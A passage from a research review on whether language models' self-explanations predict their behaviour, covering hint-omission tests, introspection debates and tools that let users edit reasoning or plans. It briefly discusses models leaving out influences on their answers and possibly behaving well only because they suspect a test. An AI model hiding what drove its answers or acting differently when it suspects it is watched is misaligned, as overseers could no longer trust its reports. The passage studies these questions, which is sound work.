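These results are compatible with the finding that models often leave out hints that changed their answers, because the two kinds of test change different parts of the input. An explanation that includes how much weight the model gives to age helps a reader predict its diagnosis for an older patient, even if the model would also have followed a professor's opinion had there been one in the prompt.

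The scoring also differs, because the hint test counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer, while simulatability averages over all the changed inputs. If an unmentioned influence determines 5% of a model's answers, the model's explanations can still predict the other 95% well.

The hint test is in effect a simulatability test in which the edit removes the hint. Other edits can also expose omissions if they happen to change something the explanation left out, as swapping the sexes did in the pedestrian dilemma.

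Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests are losing their value because newer models are less easily swayed by hints. That is a good reason to add other tests, but hint tests are still worth keeping for now, since the written hints in Young's experiments changed between 11% and 54% of answers. A user who wants to know whether an assistant was just agreeing with them needs a test of that specific influence, which a good average score on medical profiles does not provide.

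### People as predictors

All of Mayne's predictors were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. The volunteers then predicted it again with GPT-4's explanation also shown.

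After the volunteers saw the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. No group made a second prediction without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from considering each question twice.

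The volunteers' comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. An explanation was useful when it stated a rule that also answered the follow-up question, but many follow-ups changed a condition that the explanation had not covered. Some explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. For example, one volunteer reasoned that GPT-4 would consider police officers to be in danger, since its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

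Hong and Roth gave a similar task to two language models, and the explanations appeared to help them far more. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one. Without explanations, the weaker model scored only 40.5% on one type of question, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that declining to guess counted as an error. If so, part of the gain came from guessing more often. Explanations written after the answer helped the two models about as much as step-by-step reasoning did.

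On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human readers in this kind of test, and the gains Mayne reported may not hold for people.

### How researchers train models to explain themselves

To train a model to explain itself accurately, researchers need examples of accurate explanations. They make these by changing the input or the model's internal activity, observing what happens, and using the result as the right answer.

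Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with single words. For each text, they blanked out one word at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer fell:

influence of word *w* = *p*(answer | full text) − *p*(answer | text without *w*).

They then trained the model to name the word with the greatest influence on its answer. To test an explanation, they removed the named word and checked whether the answer changed. When judging whether tweets were positive or negative, the smaller of two models changed its answer 12.0% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. The second figure is not higher partly because removing a single word often makes no difference. Even the words that the researchers had identified as most influential changed the answer in only about 34%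 of the training examples. Training also helped in most, but not all, of the other settings. Models that learned to name important words also became better at rewriting a sentence to reverse their own answer.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, built more ambitious training examples from three kinds of experiment:

- *Removing part of the input.* The researchers add "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, then remove it and record whether the answer changes and to what. The model learns to predict this result.
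- *Replacing internal activity.* They run the model on "Paris is the capital of" and on "Rome is the capital of", then copy some of the internal activity from the second run into the first. The model learns to predict whether its output will change, for instance from France to Italy.
- *Describing internal features.* A feature is a pattern of internal activity that appears with certain inputs. If one appears with Tokyo, NYC and Paris, the model learns to describe it as "city names".

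The table shows how often each model correctly predicted both whether the output of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, would change and what the new output would be.

| Model predicting Qwen3-8B | After removing a hint | After replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training made a large difference to Qwen's predictions. Without it, Qwen predicted for only 8.6% of questions that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers would change.

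These results may not extend far beyond planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method by Hase and Potts improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 points on a more general set of questions. Karvonen and colleagues therefore built their training examples mainly from real conversations. An AI investigator looked for surprising responses, proposed causes and tested them by editing the prompt.

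In one case, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function adds min to a random whole number from 0 to max - 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. After the investigator renamed the two inputs a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

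The researchers trained models on thousands of such experiments to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on new conversations, conversations from a different source and planted hints, which were not in their training. This is the best evidence so far that this skill can generalise.

Users, however, usually want an explanation to tell them the cause, not to check one they already suspect. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations, with mixed results. A large Qwen model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had determined its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but a small one's did not improve. On new conversations, training made the explanations more detailed but less reliable. They helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

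### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

You can tell that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, which is knowledge of one's own state that an outside observer lacks. If a language model has privileged access, it should explain itself better than another model with the same evidence can.

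Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains.

| Models under test | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

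Models' own explanations were better than the substitutes in every family, by margins that were small but larger than chance would explain. The substitute explanations achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of what a reader learned from a model's explanation was the kind of reasoning that leads capable models to that answer, rather than something particular to that model.

Li's experiments show a larger advantage: Qwen was 25 percentage points better than Llama at predicting how removing a hint would affect Qwen's answers. But a model can do this without examining itself. A copy of Qwen that is asked what Qwen would answer without the hint can answer the question itself, and it will usually give the same answer as the original. Llama knows different things and makes different mistakes, so its own answer is a less reliable guide to Qwen's.

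Li and colleagues conclude that a model is also better at describing another model's internal features when the two models' internal activity matches more closely. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when it described its own features. Its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on the same features, and Qwen scored 70.3. A much larger Llama model scored only 63.9, but reached 74.1 after the researchers trained a component to translate Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity into the larger model's format. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a similar result for judgments about language, where similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage of self-knowledge.

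Karvonen and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour in real conversations. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on evidence about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The trained models also did no better than Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the conversation.

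### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

Training changed the models in Li's experiments, so a trained model was, strictly speaking, explaining the original version of itself. Because companies keep training their models, an explanation that was accurate last month may now be out of date.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model's explanations can track changes in its behaviour during training. For example, Qwen3-8B might originally answer A with a hint and B without it, so the researchers train it to say that removing the hint would change its answer to B. During training, its behaviour might shift so that it answers B in both cases. A model that had only memorised its training examples would still say that its answer would change, but Qwen tended to say, correctly, that it would stay the same.

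When the old explanation and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments of Reddit posts, and 63% for whether the model would refuse a request. The explanations also continued to match the model's behaviour when the researchers added other training, including conversations written to make the model warmer, which tends to make it agree with users more.

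The effect appeared only when the researchers also discouraged the model from changing its ordinary answers too much. In one experiment with random errors in the training explanations, the effect disappeared once the share of correct explanations fell to about 60%. But it persisted when all the explanations came from Llama, even though these matched Qwen's behaviour only 53% of the time. The conditions for the effect are therefore still unclear. Each model also learned to report on only one kind of influence.

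Guo and colleagues tested how the model's behaviour and explanations were connected by replacing parts of its internal activity. Replacements that changed the answer tended to change the explanation to match, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a model whose explanations had not changed to match its behaviour. This suggests the first model uses some of the same computation to answer a question and to explain its answer.

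### The case against introspection

Critics doubt that any of this is introspection, in which a model examines its own internal states. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could report their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. They were responding to a study in which a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then seemed to judge correctly whether its temperature was high or low.

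Song and colleagues asked four models for sentences that were factual, crazy or neither. The models nearly always reported a high sampling temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Their estimates of their own temperature were no more accurate than their estimates of another model's, and neither were better than chance. The researchers compare an apparent success on this task to a patient who correctly learns that she has a fever by reading a thermometer that anyone else could also have read.

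Temperature is a hard test of self-knowledge, though. The setting takes effect after the network has calculated the probability of each possible token, so the model can detect it only from the tokens already chosen. A model's failure to report its temperature is therefore only weak evidence that it can't report what happens inside the network.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examines experiments that do concern internal activity. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own internal states. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier predicted the labels equally well from the words of the input, so the models may have used those words too.

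In another experiment, researchers add a concept directly to a model's internal activity and ask whether it detects anything, and some models do. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the internal activity alone and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Two models that had passed the original test often reported this as interference with their internal activity. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a third option, the models couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from altered internal activity. They may detect that something is odd without identifying what it is.

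Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access would not be enough to show introspection. Everything a language model does depends on its internal states, including tasks that nobody calls introspection, such as judging whether a film review is positive. A model might also predict its own behaviour better than an outside model can just by simulating how it would answer, without representing its own states. Researchers would need evidence that the model forms a separate representation of those states, such as one that marks an answer as a guess.

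Guo's results do not meet this standard, because a model could keep its explanations up to date by working out again what it would answer. They come closer to the standard in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, which is that making a decision and reporting on it share computation. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" should mean. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

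### Accurate explanations without introspection

Most users can ignore this dispute. Suppose a model explains a diagnosis of heart disease by citing the patient's age and chest pain. It may have examined its own computation, or it may have stated its general opinion about heart disease, which also shapes its diagnoses. Either way, if the explanation is accurate, a doctor can use it to predict what the model would conclude about a younger patient. Singh and colleagues criticise only claims of introspection in the strong sense, and do not deny that self-explanations can be accurate.

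The dispute matters more when nobody can check the explanation. A developer might want to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test, but be unable to remove that suspicion by editing the prompt. The developer then has to assume that a model whose explanations were accurate on questions with known answers is also accurate on this one. That assumption is reasonable if the model reads its own internal states in both cases. If it succeeded on the earlier questions by answering them again or by stating general opinions, its success is weak evidence that it can accurately report a suspicion it has never put into words.

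Karvonen and colleagues gave AI predictors three tools that read a model's internal activity directly. None made the predictions more accurate than those based on the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never detected that the first had caused the second.

### What is known about deployed assistants

Mayne's study comes closest to testing the explanations people get, because it covered models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But those models are at least a generation old, the questions were mostly yes-or-no judgments about short profiles, and other models made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues used real conversations, but with open-weight models whose reasoning mode was switched off in the main experiments. The studies of training also used open-weight models, many of them small. None of these studies tested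 whether people can predict a current assistant's behaviour from the reasoning summary it displays.

To test whether a model's explanations predict its behaviour, researchers could collect real questions and save each answer with the explanation the user saw. They would then edit the questions, for example by removing the user's guess, changing a fact the explanation relied on, or rewording a sentence that should not matter. They would run each edited question many times to see which edits changed the answer. The final set should include equal numbers of edits that changed the answer and edits that did not, so that people could not score well by always making the same prediction.

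People would predict the effect of each edit after seeing the answer alone, the answer with the assistant's explanation, or the answer with an explanation from a different model that had reached the same conclusion. If the assistant's explanation improved predictions over the answer alone, but no more than the other model's did, it would be helping people understand the problem rather than the assistant. The results would be evidence that the explanation contained something specific to the assistant only if it also improved predictions more than the other model's did.

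The researchers should report results separately for the edit that removes the user's guess, because good predictions about other edits could hide poor ones about that edit. They should also ask people how confident they are in their predictions, since Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident without becoming much more accurate. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 70% would take about 1,400 independent predictions for each kind of explanation, and more if each person made several.

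## Whether people steer an assistant better when it shows its reasoning

Someone who can predict how an assistant will behave should find it easier to get the behaviour they want. For this reason, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* for combining explanations with feedback, so that users can understand a model and then tell it what to change. An assistant that writes out its reasoning could help users do this in several ways.

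### Three routes from explanation to control

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to plan a week in Japan with a day in Nara and hotels at no more than 10,000 yen a night. The first itinerary isn't what she wanted, so she reads the reasoning behind it.

The reasoning an assistant shows might reveal a wrong assumption. If the reasoning shown with a travel itinerary includes the remark that the user is probably travelling alone, she can reply that she is bringing two children, and the next itinerary should have larger rooms and shorter days. This can work even if the remark had no influence on the first itinerary, because her reply gives the assistant a fact it didn't have.

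The reasoning might instead show her which decision to change. Suppose the itinerary puts Nara on the last day, when she will be carrying luggage. If she just asks to move Nara, she may get a plan that crosses the country twice. According to the reasoning, the assistant chose the order of the cities first and fitted the days around it, so she asks for a different order. Unlike a new fact, this correction helps only if the order really shaped the rest of the plan.

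She might also learn how the assistant interprets instructions. If the reasoning treats 10,000 yen as an average over the week, she knows to write "on every night" next time. This helps only with later requests, and only if the explanation helps her predict how the assistant will handle them.

A study can easily find one of these benefits and miss the others. People can supply a missing fact through a chat box, but changing one step of the reasoning is easier when they can edit it directly. A study can detect learning only if people do more than one task.

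### Explanatory debugging

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, an email program that lets users correct its reasons as well as its decisions. The paper gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose colleague Bob writes to her about both hockey and work. If Alice moves one of Bob's hockey messages to her sports folder, an ordinary program may start putting everything from Bob there. If she can see which words the program uses to sort her mail, she can add or remove words.

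EluciDebug sorted messages with a simple method called naive Bayes, which scores each folder by

score(folder) = Pr(folder) × the product, over all words in the message, of Pr(word | folder)ⁿ.

Here Pr(folder) is the folder's share of the messages already filed, Pr(word | folder) is how common the word is in that folder, and *n* is how often the word appears in the new message. If "stanley" is four times as common in hockey messages as in baseball messages and appears twice in the new message, it multiplies the odds in favour of hockey by 16. The program sized each word to reflect this ratio and showed a chart of the folder sizes next to the words. Users could adjust how much a word counted.

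Kulesza and colleagues wanted explanations to be truthful and complete without overwhelming the reader. They also wanted every correction to be reversible, to take effect, and to have a visible result, however small. In their experiment, their program EluciDebug increased people's understanding of the system by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as a traditional program did. The traditional program lacked both the explanations and the means of correction built into them, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

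Users could take all three routes in EluciDebug because its explanations showed the terms of the formula that sorted the messages. When a user changed a word's importance, the calculation changed too. A language model has no such list of terms, and editing its reasoning may or may not change the answer.

Smith-Renner and colleagues later varied explanations and feedback separately in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020). They found that explanations frustrated people who had no way to correct a poor model. Their results also suggested that, when the model is better, designers should not ask for detailed feedback without giving an explanation. People expected the model to improve whether or not they had given it feedback. That expectation would mislead users of an assistant that keeps nothing between conversations.

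The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) describes research in which interactive explanations improved people's understanding more than static ones but took longer to use. Showing details of the model's inner workings improved understanding further, but the extra mental effort could make people doubt that they had understood.

### Editing a tree of reasoning

The closest counterpart to EluciDebug for a reasoning model is Hippo, a prototype that Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Interactive Reasoning*. It uses GPT-4o to divide the reasoning trace of DeepSeek's R1 into topics and subtopics, which appear on screen as a growing tree. For the question "Where should I travel to during the spring break?", one branch might cover beaches, with separate boxes below it for Cancun and for quieter places.

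Users can add, edit or delete a box, or have the model rewrite it. Hippo also pauses to ask a question at points that GPT-4o flags as places where the user could help, such as a line in R1's reasoning that leaves the traveller's budget uncertain. The user can answer or skip the question. When the user has finished, Hippo puts the revised reasoning back into the prompt as R1's own thinking, and R1 writes a new answer from it. Pointing at a sentence in the answer highlights related boxes, but GPT-4o chooses these by similarity of meaning, so the highlighting isn't evidence that those boxes led to the sentence.

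Sixteen people used Hippo for one personal dilemma and a plainer system for another. The dilemmas were whether to take over the finances of parents in cognitive decline who resent help, and whether to confront a friend who visits often and eats one's food without asking. The plainer system showed its reasoning as ordinary text, which people could also edit before seeing the answer. Pang and colleagues made this baseline editable because people would feel more in control of almost any system they could edit than of one they couldn't.

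| Rating (1 to 7) | Editable text | Hippo | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | .003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | .004 |
| Layout made the logic easy to follow | 3.44 | 6.00 | .009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | .012 |
| Confidence in the decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | .049 |
| Would use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | .089 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | .135 |
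| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | .147 |
| Caution in reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | .267 |

The clearest gains were in ratings of the experience of using the reasoning. Satisfaction with the response, which comes closest to measuring whether people got what they wanted, did not rise significantly, though 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate improvement. The paper reports nine comparisons but mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. Under Holm's method, a standard correction, only the gains in control and in making sense of the topics would remain significant.

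Nobody scored the quality of the answers, and Pang and colleagues state that they do not claim the edits made the answers more accurate or more personal. Participants noticed their own contributions in the new answers. One told Hippo that the friend tended to "gaslight a little", and the new answer included advice on handling that. But typing the same sentence into an ordinary chat would probably have produced similar advice.

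People's behavior with the two systems is more informative than the ratings. With editable text, only four of the 16 people added their own experiences or opinions. "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start," one explained. With Hippo, all 16 contributed something, but they rarely changed a box unless the system had paused to ask them. Hippo may have helped mainly by asking questions, with the tree providing context for them. Both systems displayed the reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how people would have done without seeing it.

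The pauses didn't always come at useful points. When a neuroscientist used Hippo for a question about memory, one pause came where R1 had written that it was "a bit fuzzy" on a mechanism. The model lacked knowledge about the mechanism rather than about his preferences, and he didn't feel like supplying it. Another participant took frequent requests for confirmation as a sign that the model was "not that good".

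### Correcting a step and finding the faulty one

Mathematics problems have right answers, so researchers can check whether corrections work. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B write its solutions to school word problems in self-contained steps. Each step gives its goal, premises and result, and clicking on a premise highlights the earlier steps it depends on. If a user corrects a step, the model keeps everything before it and rewrites the rest.

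Eighty people each checked four solutions, two of them wrong, and gave feedback on any they thought were wrong. One group saw structured solutions and the other saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

| | Structured steps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
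| Corrections that led to a right answer | 36% | 60% |

People found the structured steps significantly easier to use and more useful, but scored lower with them on both measures of performance, although neither difference was significant. The last row covers only people who recognised at least one wrong solution, which was 13 of 37 in the structured group and 24 of 43 in the other. People can't steer a model away from a mistake they haven't seen, and the structured steps may have made mistakes harder to see. Schröppel suggests length as a reason, since the structured solutions were about three times as long. The two groups also read solutions generated from different prompts, so the mistakes may have differed.

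If users have trouble finding the faulty step, software could point to it. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, which checks factual claims in a reasoning trace against web searches and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It marks suspect steps in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them. A mathematics student used these lines to follow a wrong answer back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

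ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors in a set of 13 traces, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. A plain GPT-5 prompt found fewer errors (66%), but a larger share of its flags were correct (43%). Sixteen people who tried ReasonDiag rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the interviews had no comparison group and the researchers did not report how many errors people correctly identified. Several users pointed out that the tool marks errors but does not resolve them.

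One paper, *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025), does report much better results from editing. People could delete a step and everything that followed from it, or add their own step for the model to continue from. On planning tasks such as travel itineraries, accuracy was 92% with these tools and 68% when people could read the reasoning but only accept the answer or start again. Trust rose from 2.8 to 4.6 out of 5.

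Both groups saw the reasoning, so this result shows the effect of editing it, not of seeing it. In the paper's worked example, the model counts the legs on a farm, reaches the right total of 98, then adds two for the farmer. The user deletes the last two steps, and 98 becomes the answer. A user who can make that edit already knows the answer and is using the tool to record it. The evidence is also weak. Only 24 people took part, the paper reports no significance tests, the model was Llama 2, and many of the references are about unrelated subjects, such as recognising gestures from Wi-Fi signals.

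### Approving a plan before the assistant acts

An agent, an assistant that takes actions such as booking flights, can show its plan before it starts. For the trip to Japan, the plan might be to search for flights, then hotels under the price limit, then tickets. A plan explains what the agent is about to do. It has an advantage over a reasoning trace because changing a step changes the action, provided the software carries out the plan as written.

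In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The six simulated tasks included arranging a week in Japan, exchanging currency and making a credit card payment. Some people could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the agent's plan, while others had to accept it as written. Separately, some could approve or correct each action as the agent reached it, while others let the agent run on its own.

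To edit the plan well, users had to know that the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so if a step contained two, one could be lost. The researchers taught people this in a tutorial because users couldn't have learned it from the plan. A user who didn't know it could have approved a plan that looked sensible but risked losing an action.

In a study by He and colleagues, involving people helped repair flawed plans and mistakes in execution, but it did not help them judge when to trust the result. People trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plans seemed plausible. Taking part also demanded more mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions and, on some tasks, made the plans worse.

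Whether plan editing pays off therefore depends on how good the plans already are. If a share *q* of plans are flawed, users repair a share *r* of the flawed ones and spoil a share *s* of the good ones, the share of good plans changes by

*qr* − (1 − *q*)*s*.

If users repaired 40% of flawed plans and spoiled 5% of good ones, editing would raise the share of good plans by 17.5 percentage points when half the plans were flawed, as they were in the experiment's six tasks. It would lower that share by half a point if only 10% were flawed. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, and better agents should leave less to repair, so the benefit of routine editing may have shrunk or reversed. Approval can still be worthwhile before an expensive or irreversible action, because preventing one mistake could outweigh spoiling many plans.

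Going through a system's steps has had similarly mixed results in fact-checking. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) had 233 people check claims made up of several smaller facts. Following the AI's steps one at a time did not improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the AI's advice was misleading. When people also had to judge how useful each supporting document was, their results got worse, probably because it was too much work.

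### Asking instead of explaining

An assistant that hasn't been told whether the traveller has children can either write down a guess, which she may not notice, or ask her. Asking gets the missing fact without making her read anything else, but it doesn't help with facts the assistant fails to ask about.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested clarifying questions on 180 people. Each person worked through three everyday decisions, such as planning a night in New York with a hotel within budget, a lunch place open on Saturday and afternoon activities that needed no booking. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the response followed their answers. For the other half, the researchers chose between the same options at random. In both groups, one of the three responses met every stated requirement and two broke one requirement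 each.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Asked for a change to suit a preference | 19% | 11% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions helped people get what they wanted. Requests for changes based on taste fell by almost half. This is better evidence of steering than a rating of control because it reflects what people still wanted changed. Ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

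But people who had answered questions also checked less. They accepted more correct responses and more flawed ones, so the gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed (22 points without questions and 24 with them). It was partly reasonable to accept more correct responses, since those suited people better, but it was unreasonable to accept more flawed ones when the requirements were on the screen beside the response.

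The effect was strongest on the topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of flawed responses when the flaw concerned one of these topics and 43% when it concerned the one topic it hadn't asked about. In one scenario, a person buying a smart lock says they would like to install it themselves. The response follows that choice but recommends a lock that takes two weeks to arrive, when the deadline is one week. Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. People may regard installation as settled because they have discussed it or, more simply, a paragraph that follows their own choice may look right at a glance.

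Nobody in this study saw any reasoning, so it doesn't show whether questions work better than explanations. But most of Hippo's users left editable text alone, and all of them responded when the system asked. Together, the two studies suggest that asking the user is the more dependable way to correct a wrong assumption. A question can't replace an explanation for the other two purposes, because it doesn't show the traveller which step put Nara on the last day or how the assistant interprets a price limit.

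### How often people inspect and correct reasoning

Laboratory participants read reasoning because a researcher has put it in front of them. Before trying Hippo, two of the 16 participants said they never reviewed a model's reasoning, and nine said they rarely did, meaning one to three times in ten. Only three said they did so more than half the time. All 16 used chatbots more than once a week, so occasional users may review reasoning even less often.

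A much larger study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. An automated system classified the conversations so that the researchers never read them. About half contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or an error, and in 79% of those the user took active steps to fix it. The most common step was a direct repair, such as correcting the output or supplying missing information (50%), followed by rewording the request (22%).

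Challenging the model's reasoning was among the most successful responses, with a productive outcome in 81.5% of cases, compared with 76.8% for correcting a factual error. Rewording was less successful. This fits the idea that people steer better when they can say what is wrong. However, people who challenge the reasoning have usually noticed a specific problem, and such problems may be easier to fix.

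The label "productive" may also be unreliable. A language model applied it to friction that led to clarification, refinement or learning, and no user confirmed it. The researchers had refined the instructions for each category on just ten sample conversations. In the study of consultants who questioned GPT-4, the model usually responded with more arguments for its recommendation. If such arguments persuaded someone to drop a sound objection, the conversation might still look like clarification and be labeled productive.

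The categories are based on what people wrote and don't record whether they opened the reasoning summary. A user who challenges the reasoning may be responding to the answer without having read the summary. Shao and colleagues therefore show that people often correct assistants, but not that displayed reasoning prompts them to do it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could measure this directly by comparing what users write after opening a summary with what they write when no summary is available.

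### The sense of control

Editing tools may mainly make people feel better about a system. The best-known evidence for this is *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018). Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were much more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. The size of the permitted change made no difference, so they seemed to want some control rather than a lot of it.

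If people like a control that has almost no effect as much as one that works, high ratings for control are not evidence that the control works. A company could add an edit button that does almost nothing and see its ratings rise. Schröppel's results are a milder case, in which ratings improved but performance did not. Hippo's ratings may not be evidence that its controls work either.

In Dietvorst's study, participants who could modify the algorithm made better forecasts because they used it more and it was more accurate than they were. That is a good argument for letting people adjust a forecast. The argument is weaker for planning a holiday, because the traveller knows better than any model what she wants. If a feeling of control persuades her to accept an itinerary that doesn't suit her, she is worse off.

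Control can improve results without making people feel more confident. In the plan-editing experiment, people fixed some of the agent's mistakes but became less sure of their decisions. Clarifying questions reduced unmet preferences and left trust unchanged. Neither result would be likely if control worked only by reassuring people.

For personal decisions, taking part in the reasoning may also be valuable in itself. One Hippo user thought through the dilemma along the way and felt able to decide before reading the final response. Scoring only the response would miss that benefit. The benefit is to the person's thinking, though, so counting it as better control of the assistant would be misleading.

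### The same tools with and without reasons

None of these experiments varied only whether people saw the assistant's reasons while giving everyone the same means of correction. That is difficult when people make corrections by editing the reasoning itself, as in Hippo. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving everyone a draft itinerary in which they can change, delete or lock any item, with a chat box beside it. Half would also see the assistant's reason for each item. Some people in each half would first answer two clarifying questions from the assistant, to test whether seeing reasons still helps after the assistant has asked what they want.

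Before seeing a draft, each traveller would list what the trip must include, what it must avoid and what matters most. The assistant would not see these lists, so travellers would have to explain their wishes in their own words, as they do in real life. Independent judges who don't know which group an itinerary came from would count how many of the listed wishes it meets. The researchers would also record how many attempts each traveller needed, and ask about trust and control separately.

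The drafts should include different kinds of fault, so that the study can distinguish the three routes. Some would rest on a wrong assumption about the traveller. Others would have a visible problem caused by an earlier choice, such as the order of the cities. Some drafts would need no changes, to show whether unnecessary editing does harm. Each person would then plan a second trip without seeing reasons. If people who had seen reasons on the first trip did better on the second, they would have learned something about how the assistant responds.

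The study would need about 355 people in each of its two groups to reliably detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of travellers who got everything on their list, assuming one scored trip per person. If seeing reasons made travellers feel more in control but did not raise that share, the sceptic would be right about explanations, even if the editing tools were useful.

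## Whether editing an explanation changes what the model does

An explanation works as a control only if editing it changes the output in the direction the edit calls for, and by more than an unrelated edit would. This depends on where the explanation comes in the process. A model that writes a reasoning trace before answering draws its answer *a* from *p*(*a* | *q*, *e*), where *q* is the question and *e* is the explanation, so editing *e* can change the answer. A model that explains itself afterwards draws its answer from *p*(*a* | *q*), so editing the explanation has no effect unless someone sends the new text back to the model. Editing a description of the model's internal state also has no effect unless someone converts the edited words back into the numbers the model computes with.

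### Early tests on reasoning traces

Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known early tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Their 175-billion-parameter assistant wrote only about four sentences of reasoning per problem. They either cut this reasoning short and asked for an answer immediately, or put a mistake into one sentence and let the assistant continue from there. One problem asked what percentage of a population own at least four TVs if 30% own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the assistant calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

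The table shows results for four sets of multiple-choice questions. The last two columns give roughly how often an edit changed the answer, averaged over different places in the trace.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
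| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

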